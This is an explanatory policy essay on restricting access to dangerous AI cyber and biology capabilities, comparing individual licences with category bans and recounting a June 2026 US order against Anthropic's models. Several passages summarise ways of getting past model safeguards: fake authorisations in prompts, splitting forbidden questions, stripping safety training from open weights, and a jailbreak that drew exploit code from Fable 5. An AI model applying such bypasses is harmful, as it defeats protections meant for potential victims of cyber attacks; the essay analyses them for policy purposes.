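# Licensing access to high-risk AI capabilities by person or banning it by category

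## Two ways to restrict a dangerous capability

An AI company or a government can restrict a dangerous capability in two basic ways, by individual licence or by category ban. An individual licence is permission that an authority grants to a named person or organisation after assessing that applicant. A category ban refuses a whole class of people or uses without assessing individual cases. States have long applied both methods to guns, explosives, pathogens and drugs. They became a practical matter in AI during 2026, when companies, and in June the United States government, began deciding who may use the strongest models for computer security work. In AI, the company that runs the model usually decides, and a state does so only occasionally.

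A high-risk capability is something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm if misused, mainly in cyber attacks and in biological or chemical weapons. A recent example is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to help develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. An exploit is code or a technique that uses a flaw to break into a system. The figures are OpenAI's own, though Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the 81 flaws as high severity and has begun to release fixes.

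Capabilities like this are dual use: the same knowledge or tool serves legitimate and harmful purposes. In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone preparing a patch or an intrusion. For a similar problem in biology, Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, asks whether a model should explain which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The same question, in the same words, might come from a vaccine designer or from a person trying to alter a virus so that it escapes the immune system.

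Any rule for such requests will therefore produce both false approvals, which give the capability to people who will misuse it, and false refusals, which deny it to people who would have used it properly.

### How a company holds a capability back

A hosted model runs on computers the company manages, and customers reach it over the internet, so the company can put controls between the customer and the model. Companies currently use three main controls.

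*Trained refusals* are part of the model itself. The developer trains it to decline clearly malicious requests, such as requests for help stealing passwords.

*Classifiers* are separate AI systems that check a model's inputs and outputs and block what they classify as dangerous. According to Anthropic, the cyber classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model sort requests into four classes. Prohibited uses include ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems. High-risk dual use covers writing exploits and penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. Low-risk dual use includes scanning systems that are already open to the public, and benign use includes repairing known flaws and reading server logs. Anthropic aims to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk classes. Because it sets the classifiers to err on the side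 of caution, it also knowingly blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones, which it calls a "safety margin".

*Account-level permissions* apply to individual customers. The company approves a customer's account, then relaxes the classifiers for that account or gives it access to a more capable model.

Permissions matter because trained refusals and classifiers work mostly from text that the user supplied. As Wybitul points out, an attacker can invent an employer, a job and an authorisation in the prompt. The attacker can also split a forbidden question into several innocuous ones and collect the answers. A passport or a company registration is harder to fake. Anthropic similarly holds that legitimate and harmful cases of high-risk dual use differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, neither of which a classifier can detect.

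*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a training method that isolates dual-use knowledge, which may eventually also let developers serve different versions of a model to different customers. One experiment isolated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in a model with 800 million parameters. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

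### People or uses, by class or by case

Arguments about access often conflate two independent questions: whether a rule distinguishes between people or between uses, and whether it decides by category or case by case. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that OpenAI was putting less emphasis on restricting what its models do and more on verifying who gets access. That shifts the distinction from uses to people, but leaves open whether OpenAI assesses each person individually or admits some categories of people and rejects the rest.

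Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* includes all four combinations. It relaxes the company's cyber safeguards for approved customers in three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access.

- **People, case by case.** Each applicant proves his or her identity and describes the security work in question, and Anthropic decides on that applicant.
- **People, by class.** Only organisations may apply for the two higher tiers. An individual with twenty years of penetration testing behind her is out before anyone looks at her record. A harsher rule of this kind was the order of June 2026 in which, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to two models for every foreign national.
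- **Uses, by class.** Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it fails), extortion, election interference and several other activities in every tier, whoever asks.
- **Uses, case by case.** An approved firm that wants to use Claude on its customers' behalf must apply again for each service or product. Anthropic then looks at how that service runs, who operates the model and what the customers receive.

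Most proposals combine the two approaches. Wybitul would sort answers into risk categories, then check the person asking. Users might have to prove their identity to get gene-editing protocols, and hold a biosafety certificate to get details of viral surface proteins. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, pairs a policy on which uses deserve access with identity checks like those banks run on new customers. It also suggests that applicants submit a statement of intended use, much as scientists submit a protocol before starting dual-use research.

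Decisions that look individual can also depend on the class an applicant belongs to. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons why an organisation might not get access, including the legal environment it operates in and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. If reviewers always treat such a fact as decisive, the licence contains a category ban. If applicants can overcome it with evidence, it is a rebuttable presumption, meaning an assumption about a class of people that a member can disprove in their own case.

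### What somebody has to show

People who prefer licences to bans often say that a refusal should be based on "a showing of personal risk". The phrase has at least three meanings, which lead to very different systems.

Restricting access by person can require a *showing of danger*, in which the authority produces evidence that a particular person is likely to do harm. A company works this way when it opens a model to everyone and expels the users it catches breaking its rules. The restriction can instead require applicants to prove that they are safe, with an identity document, a background check or evidence that their computers are secure against theft. Or it can require a *showing of need*, in which the applicant gives a legitimate reason for access. Anthropic asks for something close to this in its Specialized tier, where an organisation must say which activities it cannot carry out with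 the tier below.

A person can easily be safe to trust with a dangerous capability but have no need for it, or the reverse. A retired schoolteacher with a clean record may have no use for a working exploit, while a contractor who tests hospital networks needs one but may have a conviction for fraud.

In law, the burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is insufficient. The authority bears it if the authority must show danger, and the applicant bears it if the applicant must show safety or need. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be, from reasonable suspicion to proof beyond reasonable doubt. A company dealing with thousands of strangers will often know almost nothing about a given person either way, so the burden probably decides more of its cases than the standard does.

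Licences also differ in how much discretion they give officials. An official must grant a *shall-issue* licence to anyone who meets fixed criteria, but can decide whether to grant a *may-issue* licence. Wybitul's scheme is near the shall-issue end, because a user who holds the listed credential gets the answer. The company programmes are may-issue. In the rules for Daybreak, its access programme for security work, OpenAI warns that passing the identity and account-security checks does not guarantee approval. Among other factors, it weighs the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and no applicant could be certain of meeting that criterion.

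### One request under each regime

Suppose a freelance security researcher reads a public notice about a flaw in a common mail server. She installs the software on her own machine and asks a hosted model to confirm that the flaw can be exploited, so she can tell people how urgently they need the patch. The answer would also help an attacker, because many server owners will not have installed it yet.

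| Regime | Who decides | On what evidence | If nobody proves anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access, with expulsion for danger | The company | Signs that she in particular is likely to do harm | She gets the answer |
| Ban on a class of use | A classifier, under a rule the company wrote | The content of the request | Refusal, and no fact about her would change it |
| Ban on a class of people | Whoever defined the class | Her membership: she is an individual, or a foreigner | Refusal if she belongs to the class |
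| Rebuttable presumption against a class | A reviewer | Her proof that the assumption is wrong in her case | Refusal |
| Shall-issue licence | A reviewer with a checklist | The listed documents | Refusal, but with the documents she must get access |
| May-issue licence, on safety | A reviewer with discretion | Her identity, record and security | Refusal |
| May-issue licence, on need | A reviewer with discretion | Her reason for asking | Refusal |
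| Approval of each use | A reviewer | This project: the target, the permission, who receives the result | Refusal of this project only |

If users don't prove their eligibility, they can count on an answer only under open access. Licensing is better for them than a ban because it gives them a way to seek access after a refusal.

In late 2026, her access depends on which company she asks. She should expect Claude Fable 5 to refuse her on an ordinary account, because exploit work is in the high-risk class. But she can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access, which is open to individuals and covers "vulnerability triage and validation". She needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of her work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to reply within two days. If it rejects her, she can still use the ordinary models and may apply again after seven days. If it approves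 her, it can still narrow or withdraw her access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies.

At OpenAI, the same request falls under a different tier, Daybreak Red, which includes "exploit validation" and is not open to applications from individuals. She could apply for Daybreak Blue if she is at least 18, verifies her identity and registers a physical security key, but Blue covers sorting reported flaws and checking repairs, and its list of uses does not include exploit validation. OpenAI says some individuals may have Red access as an exception, but she has nowhere to send evidence that she should be one of them, so the restriction falls short of a rebuttable presumption.

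Small changes to the facts would also change how Anthropic treats her. If she has to write a new exploit to confirm the flaw, the work starts to look like exploit development, which Anthropic lists under Red Team Access and so reserves for organisations. If a client is paying her, the job counts as external use and needs separate approval, but looking for flaws independently under a public reward scheme does not.

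### Licensing users and licensing models

The policies discussed so far govern the *use* of a capability. A state can also license developers or models, deciding whether a company may build or release a system at all. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls this approval regulation and compares it with how American agencies clear aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. Before development began, the developer would have to make a case that the model is safe to release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky systems. It would identify those systems by the computing power used to train them, because a model's abilities often become clear only once it exists.

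Neither licence would settle whether the freelance researcher gets her answer. If the model fails the test, nobody can use it, and if it passes, someone still has to decide whether to give her access. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, also distinguish how capable a system may become from who may obtain a given capability. They argue that the companies' safety frameworks and existing regulations cover what developers must do but barely address who downstream may have access to the result.

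*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) sets out the usual case for regulating developers, which is that they understand their systems better than customers do and can retrain a model that turns out to be dangerous. The common reply is that governments should regulate uses of AI and leave the technology alone. User licences don't fit neatly into either position, because they control the person at the point of use but rely on the developer to run the checks. The June 2026 order in effect licensed users, although the government addressed it to a developer. Anthropic needed US approval for foreign nationals to use its models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026).

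A user licence also works only while somebody hosts the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can run a private copy. Toh and Jain note that the developer can no longer monitor or limit use of that copy, revoke access to it or update its safeguards. Users can also remove trained refusals, and Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Any restriction on open weights must therefore come before publication, and it applies to the model rather than to individual users. OpenAI predicted in February 2026 that many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. If it was right, an individual licence can keep a capability scarce only while hosted models stay ahead of downloadable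 ones.

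## How AI companies license users one by one

Anthropic's first scheme for licensing cyber capability relied on a lead over other developers that the company expected to lose soon. In April 2026 it gave only about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. The first members of the scheme, *Project Glasswing*, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco and CrowdStrike. They were to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and reported that the partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

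Policy researchers had proposed something similar a year earlier. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino et al., 2025) recommended "differential access", in which a developer deliberately gives defenders more of a model's cyber capability than it gives other people. The developer can *promote* access to low-risk capabilities, *manage* access to riskier ones by controlling who uses them, or *deny* access by default to the most dangerous ones. Even under the strictest option, defenders would come first, so that they can prepare for adversaries who later obtain the same capability. The choice depends on what the model can do, the defender's role and how mature the defender's security work is.

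Project Glasswing came close to denying access by default. Anthropic chose partners by the damage that an attack on them could cause. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which also had to meet security requirements. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A local hospital would fail this test of need, however careful its staff were. About 200 organisations had the tools, though Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need them.

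According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic was still working on a formal application process at that point. Axios also pointed out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone.

Anthropic found a way to reach more defenders without licensing each of them. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model, because a malicious user can try to steer it. A user who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert can do much less harm. From 21 August, Anthropic therefore let companies on its Enterprise plan use Claude Security to scan their own code with Mythos 5, without letting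 them prompt the model. Some risk remains, because an attacker could copy open-source code into their own repository and get a list of its flaws. They would still have to write the exploit, but they would know where to look.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Until 6 October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gave approved customers a single level of relaxed safeguards on the company's less restricted models. Anthropic then divided the programme into three tiers and added Mythos models to all of them.

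| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | Attack testing of critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
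| Users | No default limit; an individual's licence covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login; access keys replaced at least every seven days | The same, plus phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls and background checks | The same as Red Team, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
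| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though demand has made reviews slower | None |

To apply for Defense Access, an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, verifies the person applying and describes its security work. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login for this tier too and stop accepting long-lived access keys for it.

Red Team applicants must submit considerably more documentation. A company with its own team of testers must document its security programme, for example with a current ISO 27001 certificate or a public bug-reward scheme that has run for at least a year. It must name the team and its leader, give a headcount and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. It must also supply one piece of evidence of the team's competence, such as professional certifications, published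 research or a redacted test report. Government teams face similar requirements but don't have to document a security programme.

A commercial testing firm can qualify with one piece of evidence in its own name, such as accreditation from a recognised testing body or recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Smaller firms without such evidence can instead show at least a year of business registration, public information about their services, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. Anthropic warns that matching one of these descriptions doesn't guarantee approval.

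Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test systemically important infrastructure. Anthropic reviews every application "in collaboration with the US government", but does not specify whether officials advise on the decision or can veto it. The government had a larger role in June, when Anthropic needed its approval to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations.

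Organisations that qualify for a lower tier receive it while Anthropic considers their request for a higher one. In every tier, organisations must wait seven days before submitting a new application, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its discretion. Licensees must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt.

### OpenAI's tiers, from Trusted Access to Daybreak

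OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, for individuals as well as companies. Individuals who passed an automated identity check met fewer refusals when they did security work. Anyone who needed a more permissive model had to express interest in a separate, invitation-only programme.

On 14 April OpenAI added further tiers. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Customers in the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the company's main model trained to refuse security work less often. Existing members could request it if they provided more proof that they were genuine defenders. The first recipients included researchers as well as organisations.

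OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (7 May 2026) gives an example of what each access level added. A user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. On an ordinary account, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers defensive help. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but it won't run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the tool for the live target and tests it on the local server.

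The licence for this first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly removed refusals, and OpenAI didn't intend the model to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. Nothing in the example request shows that the user has permission to test the website, so the model has to rely on what OpenAI established when it approved the account. The quality of that review is therefore very important, although OpenAI also monitored use and limited the purposes it approved. At the Trusted Access level, it still blocked stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking third parties' systems.

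By late November 2026, Trusted Access had become part of Daybreak, which has Blue and Red tiers. An administrator must approve an enterprise application and, once OpenAI accepts it, switch on the relaxed safeguards for particular employees or projects. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval on top of Red, and organisations using it through OpenAI's programming interface must connect from approved network addresses.

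Individuals have lost ground under these changes. In May, OpenAI still had individual members using its most permissive models, and it ordered them to turn on stronger account security by 1 June. By November, individuals could apply only for Blue, which did less on newer models. Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but had no effect on GPT-6.2 Sol, which kept its standard safeguards unless the customer had Red. For GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models, Blue worked only inside an organisation that already had Red approval. OpenAI had said in May that it expected access to broaden as verification improved. The newer models may be dangerous enough to explain the change, but a freelancer who passed every check in the spring could have found that her licence gave her less access by the autumn.

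### Biology is for institutions

In biology, OpenAI has prioritised organisations over individuals from the start. An earlier scheme, described in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, accepted only selected institutions that already had service agreements with the company, and they had to request an application from their account representative. Approved institutions received more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocked anything associated with weapons.

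OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research, on 16 April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) named the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific as the first customers. In June, Tarre's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reported that eligible organisations worldwide could now use the model, and that those without an Enterprise account could work in a space managed by OpenAI.

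OpenAI judges these organisations on the public benefit of their research, their governance and their security. It expects them to have procedures for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person accountable for safety. It also expects them to give access only to staff with a defined and approved need. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate route for university laboratories in the United States, in which the head of the laboratory applies. Approving one laboratory doesn't give access to the rest of its university.

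GPT-Rosalind also has two tiers. *Discovery* covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. *Research* covers frontier biology and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of approved organisations can use. OpenAI monitors Research users less strictly than Discovery users, even though they have the more powerful tool, presumably because it has vetted them more thoroughly.

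OpenAI has another programme for organisations that only want fewer refusals from its ordinary models. The contract is in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Organisations must have a research purpose consistent with their "institutional mission". They promise to report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and most must cover OpenAI's losses if a third party brings a claim over their use. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund.

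These terms also come closest to explaining why organisations have priority. OpenAI says its requirements help it tell "credible, well-governed" users from people without a legitimate scientific need. An institution can divide sensitive duties among employees, supervise them and pay damages, and it has a reputation to lose. A biologist working alone may be trustworthy, but she has no one to divide duties with, and OpenAI would have to vet her without an employer's help.

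Anthropic's equivalent is more recent. *Made with Fable 5.1* announced in September that the company had developed a biology access programme with the US government and would soon enrol scientists. By mid-November, life-sciences researchers could apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, although Anthropic still described recipients as "vetted organizations". Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor safety. A licence for cyber work does not change the biology safeguards, so an organisation that needs both capabilities must pass both reviews.

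### Category bans inside the licences

All of these programmes reject some people without assessing them. Neither the offensive cyber tiers nor GPT-Rosalind is open to individuals. OpenAI also sets a minimum age for Daybreak, which excludes a seventeen-year-old even if they have reported serious flaws to a dozen companies.

The rule excluding individuals depends partly on legal form. Suppose an independent tester registers a company and reports a flaw under its name, and the CVE catalogue credits the company. On paper, the company now has the proof that Anthropic accepts from an established testing firm. It could apply for Red Team Access if it met the security requirements, including a background check on its only employee. If the catalogue had credited her personally, she would be limited to Defense Access, even though her skills and record would be the same. The rule gives Anthropic a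 registered business to deal with, but in a case like this, registration is almost no guide to the risk of granting access.

Anthropic bars every licensee from extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage, and any request that states a malicious intent. The ban on extortion probably blocks no legitimate work. The ban on denial-of-service attacks does block some, because companies sometimes hire testers to flood their systems with traffic and see whether they hold up. Anthropic accepts refusing some of these legitimate requests so that it doesn't have to determine which attacks are authorized.

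The companies also restrict what licensees may offer to others. Anthropic considers two arrangements case by case: security services in which the customer receives only work that staff have reviewed, and defensive products whose customers can't direct the model. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. OpenAI bars Daybreak licensees from extending their access to outside customers and sends companies that want to do so to a separate partner programme. GPT-Rosalind approvals also cover only internal work. Without such rules, one approved company could resell the capability to people the AI company had never checked.

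### What applicants have to prove

Most of the evidence in these applications concerns identity, need and security. Passports and business registrations, if genuine, establish who is applying. Descriptions of the work give a reason for access. The login and device requirements protect against a thief who takes over an honest licensee's account.

For its Red Team tier, Anthropic also considers evidence of competence, such as certifications and published research. These make it more likely that the applicant really does security work, but a skilled criminal could have both. Very little of the evidence directly indicates whether an applicant is likely to do harm.

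Anthropic leaves background checks to the employer, which attests that it carries them out. Anthropic's instructions don't specify which offences matter or how far back the employer must look. Individuals applying for Defense Access don't need a criminal-record certificate. For Daybreak, OpenAI weighs "risk considerations" among other factors but doesn't define the term. Its biology terms call for the customer to run background checks "where appropriate".

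The companies ask applicants to show that they need access or would use it safely. They check whether a particular person is dangerous mainly after approval, by monitoring what licensees do, and revoke access if they find evidence of danger. This is easier than predicting who will misuse a model, but it can't prevent the first misuse.

AI companies also don't strictly license users one by one. Anthropic reviews an organisation, and the organisation decides which of its people get access, so Anthropic may never have assessed some of them. On the Team plan, Defense Access extends automatically to every user in the account. Red Team licensees can add members of the team named in their application without applying again, as long as they stay within the limit of 75 and the new members meet the security requirements.

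An employer knows its staff better than an AI company can, but it also has an interest in getting the work done, and nobody at Anthropic sees the background check. I expect some employers to do these checks carefully and others to treat them as a formality.

 Careful employers and careless ones can sign the same attestation.

### Objective criteria and discretion

In April OpenAI promised to grant access using "clear, objective criteria", such as strong identity verification, and to automate these decisions over time. It wanted to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets legitimate access, and it didn't think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

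The automated identity check for individuals came fairly close to this aim, but Daybreak is further from it. Of the factors OpenAI lists for approval, two reviewers would reliably agree only on identity. They could easily differ about an applicant's risk or intended use. OpenAI may also request "trust information", but it doesn't list what would count. Anthropic made no comparable promise in its programme rules, yet it gives Red Team applicants a more concrete list of acceptable evidence, though both licences are still may-issue.

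There is a reasonable case for some discretion. Impostors can learn from a fixed checklist which documents to obtain, and a human reviewer may notice that an applicant with perfect papers has an implausible project. But applicants who don't know the real criteria can't tell what to correct after a refusal. Discretion also lets companies favour some customers for commercial reasons. OpenAI states that a purchase or contract alone doesn't guarantee Daybreak access, which is some protection, but outsiders can't check how it treats its largest customers.

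Whether the reviewers' judgement justifies these drawbacks depends on how often they are right. Anthropic and OpenAI give no approval, refusal or misuse rates in their programme rules and announcements. OpenAI says it plans to expand access to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams, but doesn't say how many people applied. The 10,000 flaws found through Project Glasswing are evidence that access helped defenders, but they don't show whether any partner misused it.

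Anthropic reported in September that its newest cyber safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests by mistake. That figure measures classifier errors, not decisions about applicants, and part of the improvement came from a rule change that lets Claude Fable 5.1 look for software flaws but still bars it from developing exploits for them. To judge the licences, an outsider would need the number of applications in each tier, the decisions by type of applicant and the number of licences withdrawn for misuse. The number withdrawn would still include only the people the companies had caught.

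## The June 2026 ban on foreign nationals

The clearest category ban on AI access so far came from the US government. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which runs American export controls, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Canadian programmers and Russian intelligence officers alike, and no official assessed people individually. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone. The government withdrew the order eighteen days later.

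Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released both on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, which gave defenders early access.

### From a bypass to a shutdown

Officials were already uneasy about who was getting Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. The *Washington Post* reported that the additions included a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government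 asked. Even before Fable 5 came out, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It led the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Jassy added that the cyber capabilities of other companies' leading models worried him too. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

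The two sides give different accounts of 12 June. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls as a last resort when it refused. A person at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., but Anthropic's other models stayed available.

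### A licence on paper

Lutnick's letter formally imposed a licensing requirement rather than a ban. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the central sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model or releasing it to a foreign person. Although this resembles case-by-case licensing, the applicant would have been Anthropic, on behalf of its foreign customers, for a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The customers could not apply themselves and had no criteria to meet.

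Anthropic didn't know what it had to prove either. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to grant a licence or lift the requirement, how long each would take and who would decide. They also asked, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), about the technical evidence and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Because millions of people immediately needed a licence that had no known criteria, the requirement worked as a ban.

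The order reached people inside the United States through the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that export rules also treat refugees and people with asylum like citizens. The order therefore covered a French engineer in San Francisco on a work visa, but not a French colleague with a green card.

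The same test applied to Anthropic's own staff. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) warned that such controls could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

### The security case and the replies to it

The government had a serious argument. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 was a Mythos-class model with added safeguards. If somebody bypassed the safeguards, a hostile state's hackers could get that capability from a consumer product. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer model ahead of safety. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they did not reach Mythos's level. A person familiar with the government's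 thinking said it would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

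Critics replied that the bypass had not unlocked any special capability. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own less capable models. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside specialists reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risk beyond those of other public models. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits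 its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

The critics have the better case on the bypass itself, because taking Fable 5 away does little to stop an attacker who can get the same help from Haiku 4.5. The government may hold classified evidence to the contrary, but Lutnick gave no details of the concern in his letter.

The broader worry is harder to dismiss. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic concedes that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present and that somebody will likely find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities. Anthropic relies on monitoring to catch such an attack quickly. An official who doubts that monitoring would be quick enough has a reason to act before anyone finds a universal jailbreak. But that reason applies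 to any developer's strongest model and has little to do with users' nationality.

Anthropic eventually made the fix officials had asked for. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stops a larger number of harmless requests during routine programming. Officials can fairly say that their pressure produced a safeguard, though the classifier restricts a type of request for American and foreign users alike.

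### Who the ban caught and who it missed

The June order restricted people who posed no danger (it was over-inclusive) and failed to restrict others who did (it was under-inclusive).

Anthropic already prohibited use of its products in China, and Axios noted that the company was keeping foreign adversaries away from its most advanced models on its own. The order therefore mostly extended the restrictions to allies and foreigners living in America. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5 before it became unavailable. Politicians in France and Britain concluded that their countries should depend less on American AI companies, which would hurt the United States well after the order ended.

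The best defence of so broad a rule is that a narrower one could be evaded. A Chinese intelligence service could open an account through a front company in Seoul or Toronto, and a ban limited to China would miss it. A worldwide ban would block this, but only by treating everyone in Seoul and Toronto as a possible front. The service could still recruit an American or steal an American's login.

The order did not apply to an American criminal who knew the bypass. Nationality is a poor proxy for the risk of a jailbreak, because a jailbreak works for anyone who types it. The order also did not cover the other models that could do what Amazon had shown. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model that same week to attack a machine with ransomware in a demonstration.

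The rule was also nearly impossible to enforce. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address suggests where a user is, but many foreign nationals live in the United States. People also reach a model through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned customers that the order could cover internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents that pass requests to the model. Each business using such software would have had to know the nationality of every employee and contractor whose requests reached the model.

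Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic could not risk guessing which users were foreign nationals. The only safe way to comply was to shut out everyone, including Americans.

With more time, Anthropic could have collected users' passports. It now asks for government photo ID from people who want its relaxed cyber safeguards, but they are volunteers seeking unusual access. Asking every ordinary user for ID would be a much larger undertaking, and it still wouldn't cover people who use the model through someone else's product.

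### Whether using a model counts as an export

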